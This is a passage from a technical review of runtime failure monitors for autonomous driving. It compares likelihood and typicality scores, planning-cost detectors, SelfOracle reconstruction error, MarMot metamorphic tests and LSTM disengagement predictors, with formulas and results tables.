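The NLL depends only on p_N. It ranks moments in the same order as the probability of failure if p_F is constant, meaning that failures are spread evenly over all possible measurements. If failures instead cluster in busy places, where nominal driving is also common, the order can reverse. In an invented example, 4% of moments precede a failure. A busy junction has p_N = 0.2 and p_F = 0.8, giving an NLL of 1.6 and a 14% probability of failure. A detour across an empty car park has p_N = 0.002 and p_F = 0.001, giving a higher NLL of 6.2 but a lower probability of failure, 2%.

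### Alarms during uneventful driving

*Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) measures how often a likelihood score raises an alarm when nothing goes wrong. The paper uses Trajectron++, a neural network that forecasts the positions of other road users as a Gaussian mixture. The likelihood detector raises an alarm if the forecast density at the position a road user actually reached is below 0.05. It considers only road users within 10 metres of the car, where the forecasts are most accurate.

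They ran this detector and several others on 527 scenarios from the public data sets nuPlan and nuScenes, divided into 3,890 forecast periods. People drove the car in every scenario, and there were no collisions. In a second test, an automated planner drove in 260 nuPlan scenarios with simulated traffic that could react to it. The detectors had to find forecast errors that mattered to the car's safety. The researchers labelled these errors by eye, without seeing any detector's scores, and found them in 3.5% of 2,568 forecast periods.

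| Detector | Collision-free human driving flagged | AUROC for harmful forecast errors |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of observed position | 58.5% | 0.693 |
| Time-to-collision | 17.4% | 0.864 |
| Reachability | 8.8% | 0.862 |
| Partial cost degradation test | 5.8% | 0.932 |
| Uniform cost degradation test | 5.4% | 0.912 |
| Ranked planning cost | 5.4–6.4% | 0.946 |

The reachability detector calculates whether a collision is physically possible if the other road user tries to cause one. The last three detectors check whether the situation has become worse for the car's plan than the forecasts implied. Ranked planning cost is Farid and colleagues' own method, and its two percentages come from two settings.

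The figure of 58.5% depends heavily on the threshold of 0.05. If a forecast is a single round bell curve over positions in metres, its peak falls below that threshold once the standard deviation exceeds about 1.8 metres. The detector would then flag even a road user who went exactly where the network predicted. A lower threshold would have produced fewer alarms, but the likelihood detector also has the lowest AUROC, which doesn't depend on the choice of threshold.

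The AUROC of 0.693 indicates that improbable behaviour gives some information about harmful errors. At its best threshold, the likelihood detector caught about 75% of these errors with a false positive rate of 46%, while ranked planning cost caught 92% with a false positive rate of 8%. Because only 3.5% of the periods contained a harmful error, about 6% of the likelihood detector's alarms would be correct, compared with about 29% for ranked planning cost.

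### How the planning-cost detector works

A planner compares possible manoeuvres by giving each a cost. In this study, the cost adds up seven weighted terms, including time-to-collision, closeness to other road users, passenger comfort and distance from the intended route. The detector takes M sampled forecasts for each road user, together with the cost the planner has already computed for each sample. When the forecast moment arrives, it computes the actual cost c* and raises an alarm if

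c* ≥ ĉ(M−n),

where ĉ(1) ≤ … ≤ ĉ(M) are the sampled costs in ascending order. In other words, the actual cost has to be at least as high as all but n of the samples.

Suppose the network predicts that another car will stay in its lane. If that car turns into the automated car's lane, the cost rises above nearly all the sampled costs and the detector raises an alarm. If it turns away, the forecast is just as wrong, but the cost falls and the detector raises no alarm. The method is still a kind of anomaly score, but it measures only how unusually high the cost is. Because it uses the actual cost, it can't raise an alarm until the other road user has begun to deviate from the forecast.

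Farid and colleagues also prove limits on the detector's error rates. They call a cost anomalous if it lies in the top share p of the forecast cost distribution. The false positive rate is then at most

Σ C(M, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(M−i), summed from i = 0 to n,

and the rate of missed anomalies is at most 1 minus that sum. The sum is the probability that n or fewer of the M samples fall in the top share p. With 100 samples, p = 5% and n = 1, the limits are 3.7% for false alarms and 96.3% for misses. With n = 9, they are 97.2% and 2.8%. The two limits always add up to 100%, so a developer can obtain a useful guarantee for one kind of error but not for both.

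The guarantee covers only the sampling randomness in judging whether the actual cost is in the top 5% of the network's own forecasts. It does not cover whether a collision follows or whether a person would call the error harmful. When Farid and colleagues set the detector to miss at most 5% of anomalies, it missed 13.9% of the errors they had labelled by hand. The best threshold in the labelled test was roughly the top 35% of costs. Many of the misses came when the forecast was vague, because a wide range of sampled costs makes even a dangerous cost look ordinary.

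The detector is grey-box because it needs the system's forecasts and planning costs. There were no planning costs for the human drivers, so Farid and colleagues substituted a weighted sum of time-to-collision and closeness to other road users. An outside monitor with its own trajectory predictor could use the same substitute.

### Unfamiliar data with a high likelihood

Unusual driving can be safe, and a density model can also fail to detect what is unusual. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a normalizing flow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers, which were not in the training data. The average NLL was 3.46 bits per colour value for new CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.39 bits for house numbers, so the model assigned higher likelihood to the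 unfamiliar images. Two other kinds of density model showed the same effect, and averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained flows didn't remove it.

Their explanation is that the house numbers have roughly the same average pixel values as the CIFAR-10 photographs but vary less. A Gaussian shows why this matters. If a model has standard deviation σ, and new data have the same mean but standard deviation s, their average NLL is

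ln(σ√(2π)) + s² / (2σ²).

The smaller s is, the lower the score. Images of a single uniform colour scored lowest of all, at 0.59 bits.

Similarly, a model of nominal acceleration in driving probably peaks near zero, so a car that neither brakes nor accelerates gets the lowest possible anomaly score. In the takeover that Wang and Zhou plotted, the driver assistance kept acceleration near zero while the gap ahead was closing. An anomaly score based on acceleration alone would have been very low for most of that approach.

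Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, propose flagging data whose NLL is unusually low as well as unusually high. For a group of M observations, their test raises an alarm if

|(1/M) Σ NLL(x_m) − H| > ε,

where H is the average NLL of the training data and held-out normal data determine ε. The reason is geometric. In a standard Gaussian with D dimensions, nearly all samples lie at a distance of about √D from the centre when D is large. The centre has the highest density, yet samples almost never fall near it.

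The test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every group of ten such images, and wrongly flagged 1% of groups of normal images. It failed for a flow trained on photographs of faces, which assigned nearly identical ranges of likelihoods to CIFAR-10 photographs and faces.

The problem grows with the number of dimensions, D. The NLL at the centre of a Gaussian is about √(D/2) standard deviations below the average NLL. For an image of 3,072 numbers, that is 39 standard deviations. For one reading of the five motion signals in Kuhn's test cars, it is only 1.6, so a reading with every signal at its average is not unusual. But three seconds of these signals at ten readings per second contain 150 numbers, and the gap grows to 8.7 standard deviations. A three-second window in which every signal stays exactly at its average is therefore suspicious and may come from a frozen sensor, but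 an ordinary NLL threshold would never flag it.

Tests on other low-dimensional data are encouraging. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) fitted normalizing flows to 47 data tables, most with fewer than 100 columns. The flows' NLL reached an average AUROC of 0.858, the highest of 14 methods. They counted the paradox as present only if most other methods beat the flow by a clear margin, which rarely happened. The flow scored below 0.5 on one table, but they didn't count it as a case of the paradox because most of the other methods did too.

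Kim and colleagues attribute the difference between tables and images to tables having fewer dimensions and weaker correlations between columns. A single reading of a car's state resembles a row in a table. A window of readings has many more dimensions, and neighbouring readings correlate strongly, as neighbouring pixels do. Kim and colleagues' result is therefore better evidence for scoring single readings than for scoring windows.

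### The choice of measurement

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) describes another problem, which affects even a perfect density model in one dimension. A change of units affects every score equally, but a nonlinear change of measurement can reverse the order of the scores. For example, time-to-collision T and its inverse 1/T contain the same information, but by the change-of-variables formula, the density of 1/T is T² times the density of T. The densities in this table are invented.

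| Time-to-collision | Density of T | NLL of T | Density of 1/T | NLL of 1/T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 s | 0.004 | 5.5 | 0.016 | 4.1 |
| 40 s | 0.002 | 6.2 | 3.2 | −1.2 |

Both densities are correct, but a monitor that uses T rates the harmless 40 seconds as more anomalous than the dangerous 2 seconds, while one that uses 1/T rates the 2 seconds as far more anomalous. Le Lan and Dinh show that a suitable transformation can give each observation any density, or make all densities equal so that nothing stands out. They conclude that developers have to state what they already know about anomalies instead of expecting to learn it from the density. For driving, this means choosing measurements in which dangerous values are rare and far from the normal ones.

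### Novel scenes and wrong forecasts

A score could identify unfamiliar situations perfectly and still miss errors. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated this with image classifiers by using the known labels as an ideal novelty detector. Even when the unfamiliar images showed classes the network had never learned, so that every answer on them was wrong, the detector's median recall of errors was below 93% because it missed errors on familiar images. Recall was lower still when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated. Many of these altered images also caused no errors. In one test, a moderate increase in brightness lowered accuracy only from 94% to 80%.

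Wiederer, Schmidt and colleagues (2023) directly compared novelty and error on traffic data in *Joint Out-of-Distribution Detection and Uncertainty Estimation for Trajectory Prediction*. They trained a network to forecast road users' paths, using 388,406 recordings made in Moscow in dry weather. About a quarter of the test recordings were made in other cities or in rain or snow. Failure here means a large error in the forecast path, measured in metres.

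The network compresses each road user's situation into 128 numbers. The researchers fitted a Gaussian mixture to these numbers and used the negative log-likelihood (NLL) as a novelty score. They also trained a second, small network to predict the forecast error from the same numbers. Both monitors are white-box, but they share an input, so comparing them isolates the effect of what each one learned.

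To measure how well a score predicts error, they discarded the highest-scoring cases step by step, averaging the error of the rest each time. The area under the resulting curve is smaller when the score predicts error better.

| Score | AUROC for unfamiliar conditions | Area under the error curve |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian mixture NLL | 0.568 | 0.440 |
| Trained error predictor | 0.523 | 0.232 |
| Random order | 0.500 | 0.536 |
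| Perfect order | – | 0.190 |

Of the methods tested, the NLL was the best at detecting unfamiliar conditions, but it was only slightly better than chance. One likely reason is that a car in the rain in another city often moves much like a car on a dry road in Moscow. When the methods were used to rank cases by error, the trained network's ranking was 88% of the way from random to perfect, and the NLL's was 28%.

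Unfamiliar conditions also made little difference to forecast accuracy. The average error was 1.23 metres in unfamiliar conditions and 1.03 metres in familiar ones, so even a perfect novelty score would have been little help in identifying the wrong forecasts. In two illustrated scenes from familiar conditions, the forecasts missed a lane change and a right turn, and the trained error predictor gave both scenes a high score.

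White-box monitors can have this problem too. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a classifier's uncertainty and the distance between its internal features are poor measures of novelty, and that larger models and more data do not fix this.

### Sorting disengagements by cause

A likelihood score is better suited to judging how familiar a situation is to the driving policy. *DRARL* applies the score to past disengagements to determine whether the policy was responsible. Its premise is that a policy trained by trial and error tends to fail in situations that were rare in its training.

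The method first trains a trajectory predictor on the policy's training history. For each road user in a recording, it samples 1,000 positions one second ahead and fits a kernel density to them. If the probability of the position the road user actually reached is below 0.01%, the method marks the behaviour as unfamiliar. It then traces each road user's behaviour back from the takeover and treats the first unfamiliar moment as the start of the cause. If it finds none, it classifies the takeover as casual and does not retrain the policy.

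The researchers took 2,400 frames from normal driving and treated each one as a casual takeover, meaning that the driver had taken over for no particular reason. The method recognised 92.5% of these frames as casual. When the researchers considered only objects within 20 metres, mistakes fell from 179 to 7. In a second test, a simulated safety driver stopped for rubbish on the road that the perception system had overlooked. The method correctly found no cause in the policy in 568 of 600 frames (94.7%).

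Both percentages measure how often the method avoids wrongly blaming the policy, not how often it finds a real cause. They are also calculated per frame, but the method clears a recording only if every frame passes. If mistakes occurred independently in 7.5% of frames, a ten-second recording at two frames per second would contain at least one mistake 79% of the time. With the 20-metre limit, this would fall to about 6%, so the limit matters far more than the two percentages suggest.

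The evidence that the method finds real causes is indirect. The researchers recreated 200 disengagements in simulation, half with a pedestrian or cyclist rushing across the road and half with a car cutting in. They retrained the policy on less than 5% of them, starting from the cause the method had identified. The retrained policy passed 82% of the crossing tests and 81% of the cutting-in tests. A policy retrained from a randomly chosen starting point passed 49% of the crossing tests and 50% of the cutting-in tests.

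The score works here partly because the takeover has already happened, so the method only has to sort known cases rather than find a rare failure among thousands of safe moments. But it needs the policy's training history, which an outside monitor wouldn't have.

### Likelihood score or trained classifier

If a developer has enough recordings of failures, a classifier trained on them is better for predicting similar failures. It estimates P(failure | x) directly and can learn that an ordinary-looking junction is dangerous and an odd detour is not. In principle, its result also doesn't depend on whether the input is T or 1/T, because switching between them multiplies p_F and p_N by the same factor, which cancels in Bayes' rule.

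The classifier's output is least reliable for situations unlike any in its training data, and a likelihood score can help identify them. Wiederer and colleagues therefore propose running a novelty score and an error predictor side by side. Running both added 0.14 milliseconds, or about 5%, to the time each forecast took.

Without recorded failures, a developer has to rely on an anomaly score, and the most important decision is what that score measures. Farid and colleagues' planning-cost detector also learned without failures, but it far outperformed a score based on the likelihood of observed positions because a high planning cost already indicates danger. The developer also needs to check the nominal recordings for near-failures, since a density model treats everything in them as normal. When Guérin and colleagues removed misclassified images from the data used to fit one of their monitors,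 the monitor's recall rose from 75% to 77% with almost no loss of precision.

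## Reconstruction error from camera images

Most of the scores described so far are computed from positions and speeds. But some driving networks steer directly from camera images, which may be the only data available to a monitor. SelfOracle, which later studies often use as a baseline, scores each image by how badly an autoencoder reconstructs it.

### From image to alarm

The developer first trains the autoencoder on images from nominal driving. The network learns to reproduce what these images have in common, such as the road, its edges and the usual light. It should then reconstruct images taken in fog or darkness poorly.

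While the car drives, SelfOracle compares every image with its reconstruction. An image consists of n values x₁, …, x_n, one per pixel and colour, and its reconstruction of x′₁, …, x′_n. The error is

e = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².

A single odd frame rarely affects the driving, so Stocco and Calzana average the error over the last few frames before comparing it with a threshold θ.

To choose θ, they fit a Gamma distribution to the errors from nominal driving. This is a lopsided bell curve for positive numbers, with density

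f(e) = β^α · e^(α−1) · exp(−βe) / Γ(α).

α controls the shape of the curve, α/β is its mean, and Γ(α) is a constant that makes the total probability 1. Stocco and Calzana choose the α and β that make the nominal errors most probable. The developer then picks an acceptable false alarm rate ε and sets θ so that a share ε of the area under the fitted curve lies above θ. For one autoencoder, the fit gave α = 15 and β = 392, with a mean error of 0.038. The threshold is then about 0.056 for an ε of 5% and about 0.065 for an ε of 1%.

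Large errors are rare in nominal recordings, so the simpler method of counting how many nominal errors exceed each possible threshold would be unreliable at high thresholds. Above the largest recorded error, the count would be zero even though false alarms would still be possible.

Stocco and Calzana justify the Gamma distribution by assuming that each pixel's error is Gaussian, since a sum of squared Gaussian errors roughly follows a Gamma curve. This assumption can't fully explain the fitted values. If pixel errors were independent and equally variable, a colour image of 66 by 200 pixels, the size they give to the driving networks, would produce an α of about 19,800, and e would hardly vary from image to image. With a fitted α of 15, e typically varies by about a quarter of its mean. This is because many pixels have large errors at the same time, for example when a shadow falls across the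 road. The Gamma distribution is therefore better understood as a flexible curve that happens to fit.

A technical report by Stocco and Calzana illustrates the method with four laps in changing weather and a threshold of 0.025. The reconstruction error is 0.0137 in sunshine. It reaches 0.0588 in heavy rain at night, and the car drives off the road.

### Squared error as a likelihood

The squared error is a negative log-likelihood in disguise. Suppose each pixel value follows a Gaussian centred on the reconstructed value, with the same standard deviation σ for every pixel and every image. Adding up the NLLs of all n values gives

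NLL(x | x′) = n ln(σ√(2π)) + n e / (2σ²).

Since n and σ are fixed, the NLL is a constant plus a multiple of e, so both scores rank images in the same order.

The fixed σ is a strong assumption. Leaves are harder to reproduce than asphalt, so suppose the standard deviation is 0.2 for leaves and 0.02 for asphalt. An error of 0.1 has a squared error of 0.01 in both places, but it contributes 12.5 to the NLL on asphalt, where it might indicate an obstacle, and only 0.125 among the leaves. A variational autoencoder can learn a separate variance for each value, as in the robot-feeding detector described earlier. Stocco and Calzana mention a driving monitor by Henriksson and colleagues (2019) that uses the NLL from such a network, but they consider its test unrealistic because it compared city streets with highways, which look very different.

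The formula also gives the likelihood of the image given its reconstruction, without accounting for how common such scenes are. An autoencoder that copies a bizarre image perfectly gives it the lowest possible anomaly score, so a low reconstruction error doesn't prove that a scene is familiar. *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable* (Bouman and Heskes, 2025) proves that linear autoencoders can reproduce an input perfectly however far it lies from the training data. For example, if the training data are pairs of equal numbers between 1 and 3, the network can encode each pair as a single number and learn to output it twice. It then reproduces (100, 100) without error, but turns the far less unusual pair (2, 3) into (2.5, 2.5), with an error of 0.25. Bouman and Heskes found similar failures in non-linear networks, on both tables and images.

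### The 2020 evaluation

Stocco and Calzana tested SelfOracle in the driving simulator of the online school Udacity. They drove ten laps on each of three tracks and collected 124,638 images, which they used to train three steering networks: Nvidia's DAVE-2 and two entries from a Udacity competition, Epoch and Chauffeur. Each network then drove two laps of every track in eight conditions: the training conditions, a day-night cycle, rain, snow, fog, and the day-night cycle combined with each kind of weather. They counted collisions and departures from the road as failures.

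An alarm counted as correct only if it came during a three-second window ending about four seconds before the failure, to leave time to react. The table gives the results for all three networks together, with ε set to 5%.

| Method | AUROC | Failures caught | False positive rate, changed conditions | False positive rate, training conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 0.924 | 77% | 11.9% | 4.6% |
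| LSTM | 0.915 | 10% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Deep autoencoder | 0.911 | 56% | 6.1% | 4.5% |
| Simple autoencoder | 0.907 | 72% | 10.6% | 5.2% |
| Convolutional autoencoder | 0.864 | 4% | 0.5% | 2.2% |
| DeepRoad | 0.799 | 33% | 9.7% | 5.4% |

The simple autoencoder has one hidden layer, and the deep one has five layers. The convolutional version processes small patches of the image, and the variational version learns a probability distribution over codes. The LSTM predicts the current image from the previous ones instead of reconstructing it.

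The simple autoencoder did almost as well as the variational one. The LSTM autoencoder ranked moments about as well as either, but caught only a tenth of the failures because its threshold was far too high. It never raised an alarm in training conditions, where the Gamma fit should have produced an alarm rate of 5%. The other autoencoders' rates were mostly close to 5%, which Stocco and Calzana take as support for the Gamma distribution. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the 5% target, ε, applies to single frames and they counted three-second windows.

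With ε at 1%, the variational autoencoder caught 56% of failures. Its false positive rate was 5.2% in changed conditions and 0.2% in training conditions. The introduction to a preprint by Stocco and Calzana gives a false alarm rate of 1% alongside the 77%, but the preprint's results show a rate of 4.6% at that setting.

Even at its best, SelfOracle raised more false alarms than correct ones. The variational autoencoder raised 405 correct alarms and 1,027 false ones, a precision of 28%. A driver would probably have faced more false alarms than that, because Stocco and Calzana counted only the first in each run of consecutive false alarms. The convolutional autoencoder, which raised no alarms with ε at 1%, was scored on 16,242 normal windows. The variational autoencoder's false-alarm rate of 11.9% covers only 8,649, leaving out nearly half the normal windows, apparently because an alarm was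 already on.

DeepRoad, the outside method in the comparison, also looks for unfamiliar images. It passes each image through a network trained to classify photographs, reduces the result to three numbers, and measures the distance to the nearest training images. It caught fewer than half as many failures as the variational autoencoder, at a similar false positive rate, and took about 45 milliseconds per image, compared with 3 for the autoencoders. DeepRoad's code was not public, so Stocco and Calzana wrote their own version. They trained it on 3,000 images, five times as many as the original used, so it is unlikely that they put it at a disadvantage.

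The most quoted result is that SelfOracle predicts failures up to 60 frames, or about six seconds, ahead, with accuracy only slightly lower than at shorter warning times. Stocco and Calzana advise caution because they designed the weather and lighting to worsen smoothly. One cycle from mild to severe and back took 60 seconds, so the scene six seconds before a failure already looked much like the scene at the failure. A monitor that only recognised bad weather would also have seemed to predict failures early. The result is little evidence of how well SelfOracle predicts failures caused by hazards that appear suddenly, such as a car that cuts in.

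### Faults inside the driving network

The main objection to SelfOracle is that, like other black-box monitors, it can miss faults inside the driving network. As Grewal and colleagues note, SelfOracle is connected to that network only through the images both were trained on. It can therefore detect a badly trained network only once the car has strayed somewhere unusual.

Stocco and Calzana defend SelfOracle mainly on practical grounds. It needs no changes to the driving network and works with any architecture, while a white-box monitor needs full access to the network and considerable expertise. They also argue that a network's output probabilities are unreliable measures of confidence. But in later tests by Grewal and colleagues, monitors based on the network's uncertainty outscored SelfOracle.

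### Altered images that should not change the steering

*MARMOT* (Ayerdi, Iriarte and colleagues, 2023) tests the driving network without access to its internals. It adapts metamorphic testing, in which a tester who doesn't know the correct output checks whether related inputs give related outputs. For example, a slightly darker picture of a road should produce nearly the same steering angle.

MarMot alters each camera image and sends it through the driving network a second time. The car ignores the second answer, which serves only for comparison. Darkening, higher contrast, added noise and blur should all leave the steering angle s unchanged. A mirror image should reverse it, so the score is

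u = |−s − s′|,

where s′ is the angle for the mirrored image. If the network steers 0.30 to the right on the original and 0.10 to the left on its mirror image, u is 0.20.

Agreement does not prove that the steering is right, since a broken network that always steers straight ahead would pass all five tests. A disagreement can also be a false alarm, if the network steers correctly on the original and goes wrong only on the altered copy.

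MarMot doesn't need activations or training images, but it must be able to run the driving network on altered images, which a car owner with a dash cam can't do. If the network has memory, MarMot needs even more access, because it must save and restore the network's internal state so that the altered images don't affect the driving.

Ayerdi and colleagues compared MarMot with SelfOracle on a small four-wheeled rover that followed coloured tape around two indoor circuits, and on DAVE-2 in the Udacity simulator. Some failures had causes outside the network. On the rover, these included 13 kinds of image corruption and physical changes such as covered lines or a flashlight, and in the simulator they were weather and darkness. The researchers caused other failures by deliberately training networks badly, for instance with wrong steering labels. They set every monitor's threshold 10% above the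 highest score in a set of normal laps, so the comparison did not test SelfOracle's Gamma threshold.

The table shows the share of failures caught. For the rover, the two figures are for the two circuits.

| Cause of failure | MarMot, mirror image | MarMot, higher contrast | SelfOracle, convolutional | SelfOracle, variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover: image corruption | 35%, 65% | 6%, 4% | 17%, 27% | 9%, 10% |
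| Rover: physical changes | 44%, 56% | 22%, 33% | 18%, 11% | 10%, 10% |
| Rover: faulty network | 100%, 100% | 77%, 77% | 12%, 9% | 0%, 0% |
| Simulator: weather, darkness | 54% | 17% | 18% | 100% |
| Simulator: faulty network | 43% | 88% | 48% | 79% |

The rover results support the objection to SelfOracle. Its variational autoencoder detected no failures of faulty networks, and a better threshold would not have helped, since its AUROC was below 0.4 on both circuits. In the simulator, the same type of autoencoder detected 79% of such failures, probably because SelfOracle was tested on the track it had trained on. A car drifting out of its lane there produces views that are missing from the training images. The rover's test circuits were new to the autoencoder, so even images from a normal lap differed from its training images. The 2020 evaluation also used the same tracks for training and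 testing, so its results may be too optimistic for new roads.

No single MarMot alteration worked everywhere. The mirror image was best on the rover but caught only 43% of the faulty-network failures in the simulator, where higher contrast caught 88%. Both raised false alarms on 20% of normal drives in the simulator, compared with 17% for the variational autoencoder. These rates come from so few drives that one more alarm adds ten percentage points.

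The mirror test also raised alarms when problems were harmless. On the first circuit, it did so in half of the laps that the rover completed despite mild image corruption, and in 53% of those it completed with a slightly faulty network. SelfOracle's variational autoencoder raised no alarms in any of these laps, but it also raised none before most failures.

An alarm at any time before the failure counted as a success. A rover with a faulty network drove for 20 to 40 seconds on average before it left the circuit, and MarMot's results for these failures barely changed when Ayerdi and colleagues required the alarm to come four seconds ahead. With image corruption, the rover usually left the circuit within seconds, and all the monitors did much worse when the alarm had to come even one or two seconds ahead.

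*A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses the image generator Stable Diffusion to create the altered images. It reports that its three versions catch 69 to 72% of failures with a precision of 61 to 66%, compared with 55% and 37% for SelfOracle. The SelfOracle figures are identical to those of 2020 for DAVE-2 with ε at 1%. With ε at 5%, SelfOracle caught 76% of the failures at a false positive rate of 13%, which is better on both counts than any of the new versions, whose false positive rates are 15 to 18%. The difference in precision is also misleading, because the new versions were tested on 480 normal cases and SelfOracle on more than 3,000, for the same number of failures. With only 480, SelfOracle's precision would have been about 79%.

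### Reconstruction error against vehicle motion

Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, compared SelfOracle with a forecaster that uses vehicle motion. Their tool, Foresee, finds near misses in simulated drives that ended safely and replays the few seconds around each one with small changes, such as a different model of car or a new steering angle for the nearest vehicle. If the replay ends in a collision, the tool has found a weakness in the driving system.

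The forecaster picks risky moments by selecting vehicles that come within 10 metres of the car and pedestrians within 50 metres, then checking whether their paths cross the car's path. For those that don't cross, it varies the car's speed and rate of turn slightly and checks whether any of the resulting paths comes within 2 metres. For the comparison, Naziri and Stocco replaced the forecaster with either SelfOracle, which ranked stretches of road by average reconstruction error, or random selection.

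They ran all three versions in the CARLA simulator on InterFuser and TransFuser, two driving networks that combine camera and laser data. The figures are the number of collisions found, averaged over three runs, with ten-second clips and up to four risky moments per drive.

| Choice of moments | InterFuser | TransFuser | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle motion | 93.7 | 28.3 | 122.0 |
| SelfOracle | 65.0 | 23.3 | 88.3 |
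| Random | 32.7 | 20.7 | 53.3 |

The motion forecaster found 38% more collisions than SelfOracle and found them 1.42 times as fast. For InterFuser, a search that tried every second of every drive found about 233 collisions. The motion forecaster found 40% of these, SelfOracle 28% and random choice 14%. For TransFuser, SelfOracle was only slightly better than random choice.

The comparison favours the motion-based forecaster in two ways. First, the forecaster used complete simulator recordings, which included exact positions and the future paths of other road users. A monitor in a moving car would have to estimate these. Second, SelfOracle is normally trained on the driving networks' own training images, but these were unavailable, so Naziri and Stocco trained its autoencoder on images they had collected from the same simulated town. SelfOracle still found twice as many InterFuser collisions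 as random choice, perhaps because nearby cars and pedestrians are harder to reconstruct than an empty street.

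## LSTM classifiers trained on disengagements

SelfOracle and most of the other monitors described above learn only from normal driving. Between 2020 and 2022, Kuhn and other researchers at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) instead trained monitors on recordings of BMW test drives that had ended in a disengagement. Steinbach, who supervised the work, described the black-box approach in TUM's *New early warning system for self-driving cars* (2021): "we completely ignore what the car thinks". Two of the monitors are LSTM classifiers, which take the last few seconds of driving data and output a probability of failure.

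### How an LSTM works

A single speed reading doesn't show whether a car has been crawling along for a minute or has only just braked. An LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, keeps a memory c that it updates with every reading. In the version now in common use, each cell has three gates. These are numbers between 0 and 1 that control how much of the old memory the cell keeps (f), how much new information it adds (i) and how much of the result it passes on (o). For a reading xₜ and the cell's previous output hₜ₋₁, the equations are

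fₜ = σ(w_f xₜ + u_f hₜ₋₁ + b_f)

iₜ = σ(w_i xₜ + u_i hₜ₋₁ + b_i)

oₜ = σ(w_o xₜ + u_o hₜ₋₁ + b_o)

gₜ = tanh(w_g xₜ + u_g hₜ₋₁ + b_g)

cₜ = fₜ cₜ₋₁ + iₜ gₜ

hₜ = oₜ tanh(cₜ).

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and tanh turns it into one between −1 and 1. The candidate g is the new information the cell could add. Training sets the weights w, u and b.

The table shows one invented cell over six seconds of driving. Its input x is the speed in km/h divided by 100. To keep the arithmetic short, the cell doesn't use its previous output, and only its input gate depends on the speed: i = σ(7 − 20x), f = o = σ(2) = 0.88 and g = tanh(1) = 0.76. The memory starts at zero.

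| Second | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (km/h) | 50 | 50 | 20 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Input gate i | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Memory c | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.28 | 1.17 |
| Output h | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

The car drives at 50 km/h in both second 2 and second 6, but the output is 0.06 the first time and 0.73 the second, because the memory still contains the slow stretch in between. The memory fades by 12% per step, so at ten readings per second, only about 2% of it would remain after three seconds. With a forget gate of 0.99, 74% would remain. Training can therefore give each cell a short or a long memory by adjusting this gate.

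### Disagreement as a warning sign

Two earlier projects predicted failures by comparing one driver with another. Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Arguing Machines*, studied Autopilot, Tesla's driver assistance system. From 420 hours of Autopilot driving, they trained a second network to steer from camera images, then measured how far its steering differed from Autopilot's:

D = Σ |aₖ − bₖ|, summed over the last 30 video frames, or one second.

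Here a and b are the two steering angles, divided by 10 degrees and limited to the range −1 to 1. The monitor raised an alarm when D exceeded 10, an average difference of about 3.3 degrees over the second. It needed recorded disengagements for testing but not for training. The researchers also ran it live in a Tesla during the evening rush hour, with a delay of less than 0.2 seconds.

The 2017 paper used 6,500 disengagements and reports 90.4% accuracy in predicting whether one would follow within five seconds. This figure is probably too high. The paper counts a moment as failing from five seconds before a disengagement to one second after it. In that last second the driver may already be steering, so some of the measured disagreement could be between the second network and the driver. The paper also uses the threshold that gave the lowest error on the same test data. According to its abstract,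 the monitor predicted 90.4% of the disengagements that human reviewers had judged difficult, and Fridman (2019) repeats this in the workshop version. But the experiment in the 2017 paper measured accuracy on an even mix of failing and safe moments.

Hecker, Dai and Van Gool (2018), in *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, trained a network to predict a human driver's speed and steering angle from camera images and the previous second of driving. They counted a moment as a failure if the network's speed or steering angle differed from the driver's by more than a set limit at any point in the next two seconds. They then trained a second network of the same design, with one LSTM each for images, speed and steering, to predict these failures.

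Hecker and colleagues split about 150,000 Swiss driving sequences into three equal parts. They trained the driving network on the first part, trained the failure predictor on the second, and tested both on the third. The separate training sets matter because a network makes smaller errors on its own training data. A failure predictor trained on those errors would have underestimated how often the driving network fails on new roads.

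In the test, a person took over at the moments of highest predicted risk, for a fixed share of the driving time. The baseline was handing over at regular intervals.

| Share of manual driving | Safety gain, limits of 5° and 2 km/h | Safety gain, limits of 10° and 5 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7% | 53% |
| 25% | 19% | 154% |
| 40% | 35% | 350% |

These gains probably compare how many failures remain, since a 350% gain in failures avoided would mean avoiding more than all of them. With 25% manual driving, regular handovers would leave about 75% of the failures. A 154% gain would then mean that the predictor left about 30%, and a 19% gain that it left about 63%. Hecker and colleagues suspect that results are worse with the stricter limits because small variations in human driving then count as failures.

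The driving network never controlled a car, and many of its "failures" were not mistakes. It wasn't given the planned route, so when it predicted going straight at a junction and the human driver turned, this counted as a failure. The second network therefore learned, in part, to recognise junctions. Recorded disengagements avoid this problem because they come from a system that was driving the car, though they have other problems.

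### The BMW recordings

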